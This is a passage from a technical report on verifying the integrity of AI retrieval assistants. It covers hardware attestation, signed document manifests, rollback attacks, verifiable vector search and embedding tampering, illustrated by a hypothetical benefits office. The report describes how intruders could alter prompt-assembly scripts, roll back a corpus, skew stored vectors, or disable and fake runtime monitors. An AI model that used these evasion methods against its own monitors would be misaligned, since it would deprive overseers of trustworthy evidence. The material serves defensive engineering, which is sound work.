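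The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second and the GPU produced 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor of the same power and $0.12 on the GPU. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.

These overheads are a poor guide to those of a system built today, because confidential GPUs remove the need to run the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. Tinfoil (2026) describes later work on the same idea with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, to run an auditor's tests against a developer's weights inside an enclave.

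The compressed model poses a more lasting problem. The design lets an owner prove that a compressed version came from a particular full model, so that the test result for one can stand in for the other. The proof of origin is sound, but the scores may not carry over. The two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, though compression may not explain the whole gap, because the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. It is safer to test the exact weights that will be deployed.

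### What customers of commercial services can check

Cohere, which develops language models, documents its attested service, Model Vault Encrypted, in unusual detail. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* described the service as still in beta. Each customer runs a small program, the proxy, which checks the deployment before sending anything and does not connect if a check fails. On AMD machines, the proxy examines the processor's evidence itself, with a fresh nonce, and uses NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority does the checking and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* adds that every response comes with a certificate the customer can keep.

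Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* goes through the measurements register by register. On AMD machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the hardware's launch measurement covers only a layer of Microsoft firmware. That firmware provides a virtual security chip, whose registers record the rest:

- the boot chain and the kernel
- the layout of the disk
- the kernel's command line, which contains a root hash for the read-only file system
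- a policy that decides which containers may run
- the operating system image

The customer can therefore trust the later entries only by trusting the Microsoft layer. Cohere's *Security Model* says that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed source, so customers can't inspect it, though attestation can confirm its version.

The documentation is less clear about the weights. According to Cohere's FAQ, any change to the image, the model or the configuration changes the measurements, but the detailed list has no entry for a weights file. The weights may come under the container policy or the workload's configuration. A customer should ask which, because a policy that approves a container may not cover a file that the container downloads later.

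Tinfoil is more explicit because it lists the root hash of the weights in a public configuration file. For an open model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and compare the result. For a private model, the hash shows only that the weights are the same as last time. Customers of Tinfoil's shared service usually verify a router running in its own TEE, and the router verifies the machine running the model. The router's program specifies which public code repository each model must match, so Tinfoil can't switch to a different repository without changing the router's measurement.

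Prem sells a similar service. For registered releases, its client software compares the machine's measurements with signed reference values by default, so customers don't have to supply their own.

None of the documentation from Cohere, Tinfoil or Prem describes measuring the documents that a customer's system retrieves. Cohere lists the firmware, operating system, containers and GPU as the components measured. Tinfoil offers storage volumes that could hold a corpus, but states that they contain data rather than code and are not part of the attestation measurement. This is understandable because these companies mainly sell a service that runs models, and the customer would often search elsewhere and send the passages in the prompt. If the benefits office worked that way, attestation would cover what happened to the $16,000 passage once it reached the service, and the office would be responsible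 for everything before that.

### What a hash means to someone who cannot read the code

A sceptic at the benefits office might object that all this only compares two long numbers. Neither the caseworker nor most of the office's technical staff can read the program behind the number. If the supplier provides both the program and the number, a match seems to prove only that the supplier has been consistent.

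The usual reply begins with published source code. The office doesn't need to read the code if enough competent and independent people can. But published code helps only if the measured program was built from it, so suppliers also aim for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets identical bytes. Cohere and Tinfoil both state that their images meet this standard.

Rebuilding an entire system on every connection would take far too long, so Tinfoil has an automated service on GitHub build each release and record the expected measurements in a public log that only allows additions. The customer's software looks up the measurement there. Cohere does much the same with its policies. An independent expert can rebuild a release later and warn others if the result differs. Because the log is public, a supplier can't easily give one customer an altered version without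 others being able to notice.

This answers the objection only if somebody inspects the releases. A log makes a bad release visible but doesn't prevent it, and the first customers to use that release may be harmed before anyone checks. In one outside review, zkSecurity audited dstack, software for running programs in confidential virtual machines. The auditors examined whether its builds were reproducible and whether its measurements captured the right events at the right time. Because the system was complex, they recommended that the developers document the reasons for their security choices. The office should see a report of this kind, with a date and a version number, before it gives much weight to the words "open source".

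Some suppliers will not publish their code. NVIDIA's guidance accepts this and suggests that companies without full access to each other's source code can still agree on signed software, measured builds and rules for releasing keys. For high-assurance cases, it recommends source review, outside audits or evidence of reproducible builds. A system that decides whether families receive housing support seems to be such a case.

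Weights are harder to evaluate than source code, even when they are published. An expert can read a server's source code and predict fairly well what it will do, but nobody can do that with eight billion numbers. The best available option is to attach test results to the hash of the weights. Schnabl and colleagues do this with safety benchmarks, and *Attestable Audit* proposes certificates for properties such as a model's score on resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text it reads). A certificate could show the office that the model with this hash answered 95% of a set of benefits questions correctly, which is much more useful than the hash alone.

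Such a result covers the questions in the test and may not predict how the model behaves on others. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a design for public funding agencies. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but judging whether the decision was good requires separate audits, bias checks and human reviewers.

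## Changes after the launch measurement

In one of the incidents at the benefits office, an intruder changed the running program after launch so that it dropped the savings passage from the prompt. The attestation report still matched its reference value because the hardware had taken the measurement before the intruder arrived. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, in which an attacker changes an item after someone checks it but before they rely on the result. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) starts from the underlying limit that measurement can detect corruption but can't prevent it.

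In the weeks after launch, a retrieval system may load code that nobody measured, or a crafted question, leaflet or tool reply may corrupt the code already running. Premise 2 fails in either case. On SEV-SNP, requesting a new report would not show either change, because the report repeats the launch measurement.

### Code that arrives after launch

After a clean launch, a confidential virtual machine can still load kernel modules, start new services and bring new executable code into memory (Mao and Chang, 2026, *PS-UIE*). The Linux kernel includes a standard tool for checking such changes, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program opens or runs a file that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashes the file. It can then add the hash to a register in a security chip, or block the file if the hash is wrong.

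This check can miss interpreted code. A program written in a language such as C is compiled into a file of machine code, which the kernel runs directly. A Python program stays a text file, which another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. If IMA's policy covers only the files that the kernel runs, the log will show a correct hash for the interpreter no matter which script it reads. The intruder at the benefits office could therefore edit the few lines of Python that assemble the prompt without changing any compiled program.

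Better configuration solves the problem for scripts stored as files. *Attestable Audit* gives an example in which IMA records the hash of a server's script and the verifier checks that entry. *Secure and Privacy-Aware Data Dissemination for Cloud-Based Applications* (2018) describes a modified Python interpreter for SGX enclaves that hashes each program and compares the hash with an expected value before running it. A read-only file system with a measured root hash, such as Cohere's, also covers any script stored on it. The problem is harder to solve for code that never exists as a file because the program fetches it over the network or generates it in memory.

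Mao and Chang built a stricter check for SEV-SNP, which offers four privilege levels inside one virtual machine. Their monitor runs at the highest level and Linux runs below it. Before Linux makes a file's contents executable, it calls the monitor, which hashes them and looks for the hash in a signed policy. The monitor also blocks requests to make memory executable if no file backs it. That rule stops injected code, but it could also stop some just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code as a program runs and are common in AI software. The monitor checks compiled programs and libraries, so a Python script would still need separate protection.

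Under this system, a 4-kilobyte program took about 1.1 times as long as normal to start, and a 1-megabyte program took about 9 times as long. The delay would seriously slow a machine that constantly starts programs, but it would have little effect on a search server that starts once and runs for weeks.

### Inputs that corrupt a running program

A memory-corruption bug is a programming mistake that lets an input overwrite memory it shouldn't reach. An attacker who finds one may be able to insert instructions, make the program run its existing instructions in the wrong order, or change a single stored value, such as the one that records whether a user is an administrator. An attack that changes only stored values is called a data-only attack. None of these attacks changes the files on disk, so the launch measurement and IMA's log both stay correct.

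A TEE does not remove these bugs. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux is as vulnerable to crafted inputs and rootkits (malicious software that takes over the kernel and hides there) inside a confidential virtual machine as it is anywhere else. This is a particular risk for retrieval systems because they process files and messages from many outsiders. For example, a flaw in the code that reads PDF files could let an attacker use one crafted PDF to take over the program that prepares the corpus.

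Thomas and colleagues start a new process for each message, so a crafted message can corrupt only the process that handles it. The benefits office could likewise use a new process for each leaflet it reads and each prompt it assembles. It could not restart the model server for every question, because the server would have to load many gigabytes of weights each time.

### MITRE's draft framework for continuous attestation

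If a machine can change after launch, an obvious response is to keep checking it. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, published a draft design for this in May 2026. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the evidence comes in three layers:

| Layer | What the relying party wants to know | Examples of evidence | Verdicts |
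|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with sound firmware? | The signed hardware report, firmware versions, and a separate report for each GPU | Pass or fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software what the operator and vendor intended? | Hashes and signatures of containers, IMA's log from start-up | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Has the kernel stayed intact, and are the programs behaving as expected? | Hashes of key kernel tables, the list of kernel modules, new processes, outgoing connections | Pass, alert or fail |

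Software inside the TEE gathers the evidence. An appraiser compares it with reference values, and a publisher sends signed verdicts to the relying party. The runtime check repeats every 60 seconds by default, and the relying party should also be able to request an immediate check.

A failure in any active layer makes the overall verdict a failure. An alert without a failure leaves the machine trusted but warns the relying party, which is useful while the operator is learning what normal behaviour looks like. After a failure, the relying party should withdraw the machine's keys. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine rather than repairing it.

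The host carries these verdicts across the network and might resend an old pass to hide a new failure. Each verdict therefore includes a number from a counter that only goes up, and the publisher signs the number together with the verdict and the time. The relying party rejects any verdict whose number is not higher than the last one it saw. The host might also block the messages, so the relying party treats silence for twice the checking interval (two minutes by default) as a failure. A restart resets the counter, and the relying party must then discard its earlier trust and demand a complete new check.

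How much this would help the benefits office depends on how the intruder changed the program. An unapproved kernel module should show up within about a minute, but an edited Python script might not show up at all, because dropping a passage from a prompt requires no new process or unusual connection. For interpreted code, Spina and colleagues recommend adding behavioural monitoring, but they concede that it misses attackers who stay within the expected pattern. They also place data-only attacks outside the framework's scope. The draft includes a signed register of approved retrieval sources and rules for tying reports to connections, but neither would reveal the edited script.

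Spina and colleagues report no trial of their framework design and list an open-source reference implementation as future work. The companies Fr0ntierX and Invary co-wrote the draft with MITRE, and its most thorough kernel check calls for a specialised monitoring service. Invary has a commercial interest here, since it lists kernel security and confidential computing among its use cases on its website, which also features the paper by Thomas and colleagues.

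That paper comes closest to a test, though not an independent one, since Paul Rowe, Joshua Guttman and Perry Alexander helped write both documents. Thomas and colleagues built a layered system around a filter that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. With a check every 15 seconds, the filter handled 82,956 messages in ten minutes, 1.3% fewer than the 84,060 it handled without checks. A full check took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds to inspect the kernel. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an emulated security chip, so they show that frequent checks can have little effect on throughput, but not how much they would slow a confidential machine with GPUs.

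### EXIA: attesting the inputs

*EXIA*, which Huang, Kao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, checks a program's inputs instead of monitoring its behavior. Memory-corruption attacks start when a program receives input its user did not expect. If a checker can confirm every input since a clean launch, it can rule out an attack through a malicious input.

A recording layer runs at a higher privilege level than the protected program. Before passing each input to the program, it hashes the input and adds the hash to a chain. As with TDX's updatable registers, the chain's final value depends on every input and their order. If an attacker's input corrupts the program, the program can't erase that input's hash, because the layer has already recorded it and the program can't write to the layer. Replies from the operating system also count as inputs. The user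 computes the same chain from the inputs they meant to send and compares the two values. If they match, and the launch measurement was correct, the program received exactly what the user expected. The program may still contain bugs, but only the user's own inputs can have triggered them. Huang and colleagues describe this as turning security problems into reliability problems.

This method can catch data-only attacks, which MITRE's framework excludes, because it doesn't depend on the program behaving oddly. It also goes further than encrypting or signing the inputs. Huang and colleagues point out that the software that handles encrypted connections may have memory bugs, which a malicious host can exploit.

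They built one prototype on an AMD SEV-SNP server and another on Penglai, a research TEE for RISC-V processors, which they ran in an emulator. They also wrote two small programs with deliberate memory bugs and report that EXIA countered the attacks on both. The extra running time was small in most tests:

| Task | Platform | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Training two small image classifiers | SEV-SNP | 0.4–5.9% |
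| Running those classifiers | SEV-SNP | 0.5–18.3% |
| Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 | Penglai, emulated | 0.47% |
| Database commands in SQLite | Penglai, emulated | 0.3–1.4% |

For the classifiers, the overhead was highest with small batches of inputs. Most of the overhead comes from hashing, which took 1.51 milliseconds for each 4 kilobytes on the AMD server. A 20-kilobyte prompt would add about 8 milliseconds, too little to notice. But at that rate, hashing a 15-gigabyte model would take about an hour and a half, while PAL\*M hashed one in 27 seconds. A full-sized retrieval system would therefore need a much faster implementation, as well as support for GPUs, which these tests did not use.

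The checker also has to know every input, which is a more basic limit. The benefits office might be able to do this for its own assistant, because it holds the approved passages and could log all its caseworkers' questions in order. It would also need its own copy of each reply from the ministry's rates service. A member of the public using a shared assistant could not know every input, because the same chain includes other people's questions, which are private.

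An expected input can also be harmful. If a crafted leaflet gets into the approved corpus, the office will include it in its own calculation and the two values will match. Huang and colleagues also have to assume that the recording layer is sound, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing).

### A monitor inside the machine it judges

All of these runtime checks depend on software running on the machine they check. An intruder who controls the kernel could give the monitor false data or replace it with a program that always reports success. Repeating the check every minute would then only produce more false reports. Thomas and colleagues accept in principle that runtime evidence needs a foundation outside itself, and they place that foundation in hardware.

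Spina and colleagues reply by placing the appraiser inside the TEE or next to it, where the host can't easily interfere and the appraiser can examine gigabytes of private kernel data without sending them anywhere. The appraiser may run at a higher privilege level than the system it checks. They add that the publisher lacks the keys to forge evidence, and that an append-only public log would expose a publisher that hid a failure. They acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes, so they recommend including a hash of its settings in the image evidence.

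The log, the counter and the rule about silence protect against a party that relays the appraiser's results dishonestly, but the objection is that the appraiser itself may be dishonest. The main protection against that is privilege separation, which the draft does not require. The draft also allows the appraiser to run as a companion container in the same TEE, where it may share a kernel with the programs it checks. An intruder who controls that kernel could probably defeat the appraiser and still report the correct hash for its settings. A relying party should therefore ask which arrangement a supplier uses before giving much weight to repeated passing results.

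Even a well-placed monitor may depend on the operating system for information. Mao and Chang's monitor makes its decisions where Linux can't interfere, but it relies on Linux to signal when a program is about to start. They assume that Linux does so reliably, which a rootkit could prevent. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, the kernel checker caught a standard malicious module, but they showed that a corrupted kernel could disable IMA, after which an attacker could replace the checker with a dummy. They excluded attackers with that much knowledge of the system and recommended moving the checker to a separate virtual machine. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) proposes a similar separation on Arm processors, placing the measuring code in a protected area that an attacker can't reach by taking over the application.

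Rowe proves that if a system measures its deeper components before the ones that depend on them, attackers can corrupt a component undetected only if they have just corrupted something it relies on, or have corrupted something deeper still. With a privileged monitor, the chain ends at the hardware and a fairly small program that the hardware measured at launch. EXIA's AMD version adds about 2,000 lines of trusted code, which outsiders can review far more easily than a whole operating system. The objection is therefore strong against a monitor that shares a kernel with its target, but much weaker against one that the hardware isolates from it.

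With a check every 60 seconds, an intruder would still have time to alter one answer and restore the program before the next check. The benefits office could request an immediate check before any decision that stops a family's payments, which would leave the intruder only the few seconds between the check and the answer.

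## Signed manifests for the documents

An unaltered program will still give a wrong answer if it reads the wrong passages. In one incident at the benefits office, the host restored an old copy of the disk, and the assistant turned the claimant down under last year's $10,000 savings limit. Premise 3 rules this out by requiring the passages to be both approved and current. A signed manifest makes approval fairly easy to check, but a valid signature doesn't show that the manifest is the latest one.

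Researchers have studied attacks on document collections far more than ways of securing them. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 works by the stage each mainly acts at. They counted 42 attacks that plant or alter material before the search runs, but only 4 defences that protect the collection itself. A manifest would stop text that an attacker adds to the collection without approval, but not harmful text that the office approved by mistake.

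### A list of hashes, or a tree

For a small corpus, the manifest can be a plain list. The office hashes each of its 1,024 passages, lists the hashes with a version number, and signs the whole list. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 32,768 bytes. To check a passage, a program verifies the signature, hashes the passage and looks for the result in the list. The office should hash each passage together with its leaflet number and heading. Otherwise, someone could present a genuine paragraph about one benefit as the rule for another.

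The checker needs the whole list, which is long when the corpus is large. A hash tree, like the one Tinfoil uses for model weights, reduces the list to a single hash. The office pairs the 1,024 passage hashes and hashes each pair, which gives 512 new hashes. It repeats this to get 256, and after ten rounds in all, only one hash, the root, remains. The office then signs the root and the version number.

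Suppose the caseworker's computer has the signed root and receives the savings passage from a server it doesn't trust. To prove that the passage belongs to the corpus, the server also sends the neighbouring hash from each of the ten rounds, s₁ to s₁₀. The computer hashes the passage to get h₀ and then works its way up the tree:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, sₖ), for k = 1 to 10

It swaps the two inputs wherever the neighbour is on the left. If h₁₀ equals the signed root, the passage is in the approved corpus. The whole proof is 10 hashes, or 320 bytes. A forger who changed $16,000 to $1,600 would have to find other inputs that lead to the same root, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

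The proof grows by one hash each time the corpus doubles. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests on a Wikipedia dataset with about 107 million entries. A plain list of hashes for that dataset would take 3.4 gigabytes, but a proof for one entry would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Proofs for several entries can also share hashes. In a 12-entry example from the paper, proving seven entries takes four extra hashes, the same number as proving one.

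With only 1,024 passages, the benefits office could send the whole list and lose very little. A tree is more useful for a large corpus that outsiders need to check, because they have to store only the root.

### Old versions, withheld updates and stolen keys

Last year's manifest still has a valid signature. Software publishers have the same problem with old releases, and the specification of The Update Framework, a design for delivering software updates safely, lists several attacks that apply equally well to a corpus:

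- **Rollback:** someone gets a client to accept an older version than it has already seen.
- **Freeze:** someone keeps sending the same outdated version, so the client never learns that a newer one exists.
- **Mix-and-match:** someone combines files from different releases, such as this year's savings limits and last year's exemptions.
- **Key theft:** someone steals a signing key and uses it to approve files of their own.

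Version numbers prevent rollback, because the client can reject any number lower than the highest it has seen, but they don't prevent a freeze, in which the client never sees the newer number. To guard against a freeze, the publisher gives each manifest an expiry date. An early draft of the framework's client specification, which Nmap hosts on its website, requires the client to end the update with an error if that date has passed.

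Expiry dates force the publisher to sign again at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these repeated signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as the framework's most controversial part, because they address quite a narrow threat. The threat is serious for the benefits office, because a host that withheld January's leaflets for a month could cause a month of wrongful refusals. If the manifest expired after a day, the assistant would stop using the old leaflets within a day, but it would also stop working if the office's signing server broke down over a long weekend.

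To limit the damage from a stolen key, the framework gives separate keys to separate roles. The standard for Uptane, which adapts the framework to cars, describes the same roles. At the benefits office, they might work like this:

| Role | What its keys sign | Who might hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, including replacements for stolen keys | Three senior officials, any two of whom must sign |
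| Targets | The hashes of the approved passages | The official responsible for approvals |
| Snapshot | A statement of which lists belong to the same release | A publishing server |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | A server that signs every day |

An attacker who broke into the timestamp server could make an old snapshot look current for a while, but couldn't add a passage. Someone who stole only the approving official's key could sign a false passage but couldn't publish it as part of a release. These limits depend on the office keeping the keys apart, because anyone who broke into a server holding all of them could both sign a false passage and publish it.

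The assistant has to remember the highest version number it has seen, which is harder in a TEE. If it stores that number on the host's disk, the host can restore the old number together with the old corpus. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that runs inside a TEE and keeps its index on an untrusted disk. The system encrypts and authenticates everything on the disk, but its design still assumes that a separate mechanism prevents the host from replaying old data. The paper's examples are a counter that can't go backwards and a protocol in which several machines keep track of the latest state. Expiry dates similarly depend on a clock that the host can't set back.

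The benefits office has a simpler solution because it publishes the manifest itself. Its own computers have the current version number, say 14, and can reject any assistant that reports a different one.

### Public logs of corpus versions

A member of the public doesn't know which version is current and can't tell whether a publisher has signed two different manifests and labeled both version 14, perhaps showing one to auditors and the other to everyone else.

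A transparency log makes this kind of deception much easier to detect. The publisher adds the root of every new manifest to a public record that only allows additions. The log is a hash tree, so anyone who saved its root earlier can ask for a short proof that the current log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order. If the assistant accepts only manifests that appear in the log, the publisher can't use a secret version without leaving evidence. The log needs to contain only roots and version numbers, so the documents can stay private.

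As with the software logs that Tinfoil uses, someone has to check the log. Monitors also need to compare the logs they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search service that publishes a root for each version of its corpus. The threats it considers include answering from an old or mixed version, and the service can prove which version produced an answer. But the paper leaves it to signed bulletins or transparency logs to establish which version is current, and does not build either.

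### Joining the manifest to the attestation report

A manifest protects the caseworker only if the assistant checks it. Attestation can supply evidence that it does:

1. The developers build the public root key into the assistant's program, so the launch measurement covers both the key and the code that uses it.
2. At start-up, the program fetches the manifest and checks its signatures, version number and expiry date.
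3. When the search returns a passage, the program copies it into protected memory, hashes it and compares it with the manifest. It leaves any unlisted passage out of the prompt.
4. When the office asks for an attestation report, the program fills the free field with a hash of the nonce, the manifest's root and its version number.

The office can then infer from the measurement that the program refuses unlisted passages, and from the free field which list it was using. As with the model weights, the program has to check the copy in protected memory, not the one on the host's disk. At the speed at which PAL\*M hashed a model, checking a 2-kilobyte passage would take about four microseconds.

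The developers could instead build the manifest's root into the program, but they would then have to remeasure the system for every revised leaflet.

### A live database

The office's leaflets change every few weeks, so an official can approve each release. Many retrieval systems, however, search databases that change all day, such as case files or stock records. The draft framework from MITRE is meant to cover both. Spina and colleagues propose a signed register of the sources a retrieval system may use. An entry can be the hash of a document corpus or the network address of a vector database. The platform's operator sets the limits within which customers may add their own sources. While the system runs, software in the kernel checks each outgoing connection against the register and blocks or reports any connection to an unlisted source.

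A matching corpus hash in the register shows that every passage is exactly what the signer approved, while a matching address shows only that the system contacted the right database. If an intruder with a stolen password changed $16,000 to $1,600 in that database, the address would stay the same and the connection would pass the check. Checking the address is still worthwhile because it would stop the assistant from querying an attacker's own server.

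A hash tree can keep up with fairly frequent changes. When one of 1,024 passages changes, the database has to recompute only 11 hashes to get the new root. Approval is harder, because an official can't examine every change to a database that changes every minute. A server that automatically signs whatever the database contains will also sign the intruder's $1,600.

Another approach is to control and record how changes are made. 徐, 塚田 and colleagues (2025) propose a design from the Japanese telecoms company NTT in *TEEを活用した安全な RAGデータベース作成・管理方式* (roughly, "a secure way to create and manage RAG databases using TEEs"). They point out that access controls determine who may work on a database but don't show what those people did. In their design, all loading and tuning of the database happens inside a TEE, which accepts only a fixed set of commands from outside contractors. Each operation leaves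 a signed record of the time, the person and the data affected, and auditors receive these records with an attestation report.

With such a system, an auditor could trace the $1,600 to a particular account and time. This could deter a dishonest contractor, but it wouldn't stop someone with permission from making a wrong entry. NTT's researchers had not yet built a prototype, so the cost is unknown.

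### An approved passage may be the wrong passage

Each of the 1,024 passages at the benefits office has a valid 320-byte proof, including those unrelated to housing. If the host ran the search, it could answer the caseworker's question with an approved passage about another benefit, whose savings limit is $6,000, and every hash and signature would still be correct. A search provider could also stop each search early to save money, or favour a sponsor's passages.

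To detect this, the caseworker needs evidence that the search ran properly. Most large indexes are approximate, so researchers aim to show that the results match what the agreed search method would return from the agreed index. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) defines its guarantee this way and treats the quality of the index separately. If someone altered the vectors before the provider committed to the index, a correctly executed search could still miss the savings passage.

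With a corpus this small, the office could avoid the problem by repeating the search itself. If each vector has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the vectors take up about 4 megabytes in total, and an ordinary computer can compare a question with all of them almost instantly. For millions of passages, the office would need to either have the search run inside a TEE or ask the provider for a cryptographic proof.

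### Running the search inside a TEE

A TEE can run an ordinary search program, and the attestation report then covers that program like any other measured code. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes tests of three search methods with the widely used Elasticsearch database inside Intel TDX. One method ranked documents by keywords, another also re-ordered the keyword results with a neural network, and the third compared vectors. The searches were 6 to 7% slower than without protection.

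Memory can be a bigger constraint than speed. Rathee and colleagues calculate that an index of 20 million vectors, at 3 kilobytes each, needs 64 gigabytes of protected memory, but only about 2 gigabytes if most of it stays on disk. The host can then observe which parts of the disk the program reads, which may reveal what people are asking about. Onyx hides this pattern, and still answered in 12 milliseconds and handled about 70 queries a second with a single virtual processor. Other leaks may remain, because Yaluhin found that every TEE-based design in the survey did not address the side channels it was most exposed to. These side channels mainly threaten the secrecy of claimants' questions, but they could also undermine integrity if they exposed a signing key.

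### Proving that the search was correct

A cryptographic proof lets the user check a search without trusting the machine that ran it. In the most direct method, the provider sends every vector that the search examined, with hash-tree proofs, and the user's computer repeats the search. Zhou and colleagues tried this on about a million vectors of 3,072 numbers each, and the evidence for one question came to 77.61 megabytes, 93% of which was vectors.

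Their own system, VIDA, replaces each vector it would send with a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to the vector without containing it. One combined proof then shows that the provider calculated all the distances correctly, and the user's computer uses those distances to retrace the search. For 400 results from the same dataset, the fastest version took 519 milliseconds from the question to the end of the check, compared with 6,109 milliseconds for an earlier system that sent the vectors.

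VIDA shows the user parts of the index. Providers with valuable or private collections may prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the result. Atlas produces such proofs for a common type of index, a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search starts at a fixed point and keeps moving to vectors closer to the question. Avramov and colleagues point out that no short certificate can confirm the search's result, so the proof has to cover every step. The proof shows that each link and vector came from the committed index, that the distances are right, and that the search always explored the closest remaining candidate.

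The published costs vary widely:

| System | What it searched | Cost per question | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch inside TDX | Standard text-search benchmarks | 6–7% more time | The hardware and the measured code |
| Onyx | 20 million vectors, mostly on disk | 12 ms | The same, plus separate protection against replay |
| VIDA | 1 million vectors of 3,072 numbers | 0.5 s, including the user's check | Cryptography and the owner's signed index |
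| V3DB | 65,536 slots, 256 numbers per vector | 24 s and 447 GiB of memory to make a proof | Cryptography and the committed index |
| Atlas | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 2.0 s to make a proof | Cryptography and the committed index |

The tests used different machines and data, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Vector length strongly affects Atlas in particular. In a complete retrieval system with ordinary text vectors, each proof took 13.3 seconds. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds, but lowered the answers' F1 scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, by 3.5 to 6.1 points. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, and took 70 milliseconds for the 100-million-vector index.

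A valid proof doesn't mean the search was good. On a standard test with a million vectors, V3DB ranked the true nearest vector first for only about half of the questions. An ordinary search with the same kind of compressed index did no better, so the proof didn't cause this. The nearest vector was in the top 100 for 96% of questions, but an assistant that copies only the top few passages into its prompt would often leave it out.

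For the benefits office, running the search inside the TEE is the better choice. The office already relies on the hardware to protect the model and the program that assembles the prompt, and a proof of the search alone would not change that. Proofs are more useful when a separate company runs the search on ordinary servers, or when someone disputes a result later. Qiu and colleagues designed V3DB for disputes, so the provider answers at normal speed and makes a proof only when a user challenges a result. A claimant appealing against a refusal months later could ask for proof of what the search should have returned on the day of the decision, as long as the provider had kept that version of the index. The provider could still refuse to produce a proof, but a tribunal might hold that against the provider.

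## Whether the search index matches the documents

A search can run correctly on an index that doesn't match the documents. Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner who built and signed the index was honest, and the search system of Rathee and colleagues starts from a finished index. If someone altered the benefits office's vector for the savings passage beforehand, neither system would detect the change. Premise 4, that the index corresponds to the passages, therefore needs separate evidence.

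### What a signature on a vector proves

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, November 2026) tests this premise. It studies assistants that run on small offline computers, for example at industrial sites. These devices receive new documents in signed packages that contain both the text and ready-made vectors, because computing vectors on the device is slow. A Raspberry Pi 5, for example, took about 29 minutes to compute vectors for 950 passages.

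The publisher's signature does not prove that the vectors were computed from the text. An insider with the signing key, or an intruder in the publisher's build system, could therefore sign approved text together with vectors that make the search favour the wrong passage. People reviewing the text would find nothing wrong with it.

Signing every vector separately gives better protection against later changes. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) proposes VectorPin, a format that gives each vector a signed record containing a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector and the name of the embedding model. If anyone changes the vector afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Wanger surveyed seven widely used vector stores and found none that checked stored vectors by default, so VectorPin would be an improvement. But Wanger acknowledges that anyone who controls the signing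 process can sign a bad vector, which will then pass the check.

The timing of the check also matters. Wanger suggests that the retrieval service should verify each passage's record before sending the passage to the language model. This would not have helped the caseworker, because the altered vector kept the savings passage out of the results. The service would have checked only the passage it found, whose record was valid. Wanger also recommends checking every stored vector nightly or hourly, which would have caught the change.

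### Why the same text gives slightly different vectors

Someone who doesn't trust the signer can run each passage through the embedding model again and compare the new vector with the stored one. But the two may differ slightly even if the signer was honest. Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An embedding model performs many additions, and their order depends on the processor, the software and the batch size (the number of texts processed together).

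Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these differences on several machines. With 32-bit numbers, the software package PyTorch gave slightly different vectors when the batch size changed. Another package, ONNX Runtime, did so when the type of processor changed. The largest angle between two such versions of a vector was 0.04°.

The differences were far larger with 8-bit arithmetic, which small devices often use to save time and memory. For the smaller of the two embedding models in the study, the median angle between a vector computed with 8-bit numbers and one computed with 32-bit numbers was about 17°. Rounding in the study's 8-bit method also depends on the other texts in the batch, so the same passage can get a different vector in a different batch.

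Embedding models can still produce repeatable vectors when their configuration is fixed. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that vectors were identical across five runs in each of eight configurations, but changed when the number format changed. But a busy online service can't keep its configuration constant. Willison (2025) quotes researchers who attribute most of the variation in language models' output to changing load, which changes the batch size.

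A publisher and a checker will rarely have identical machines and settings, so the checker can avoid false alarms by accepting any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least a tolerance τ, such as 0.999.

### The margin law

A tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets through tampering of the same size. How much harm that can do depends on how clearly the right passage beats its rivals. Let θ₁ be the angle between a question q and the vector of the right passage, and θ₂ the angle between q and the nearest wrong passage. The angular margin is

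m(q) = θ₂ − θ₁

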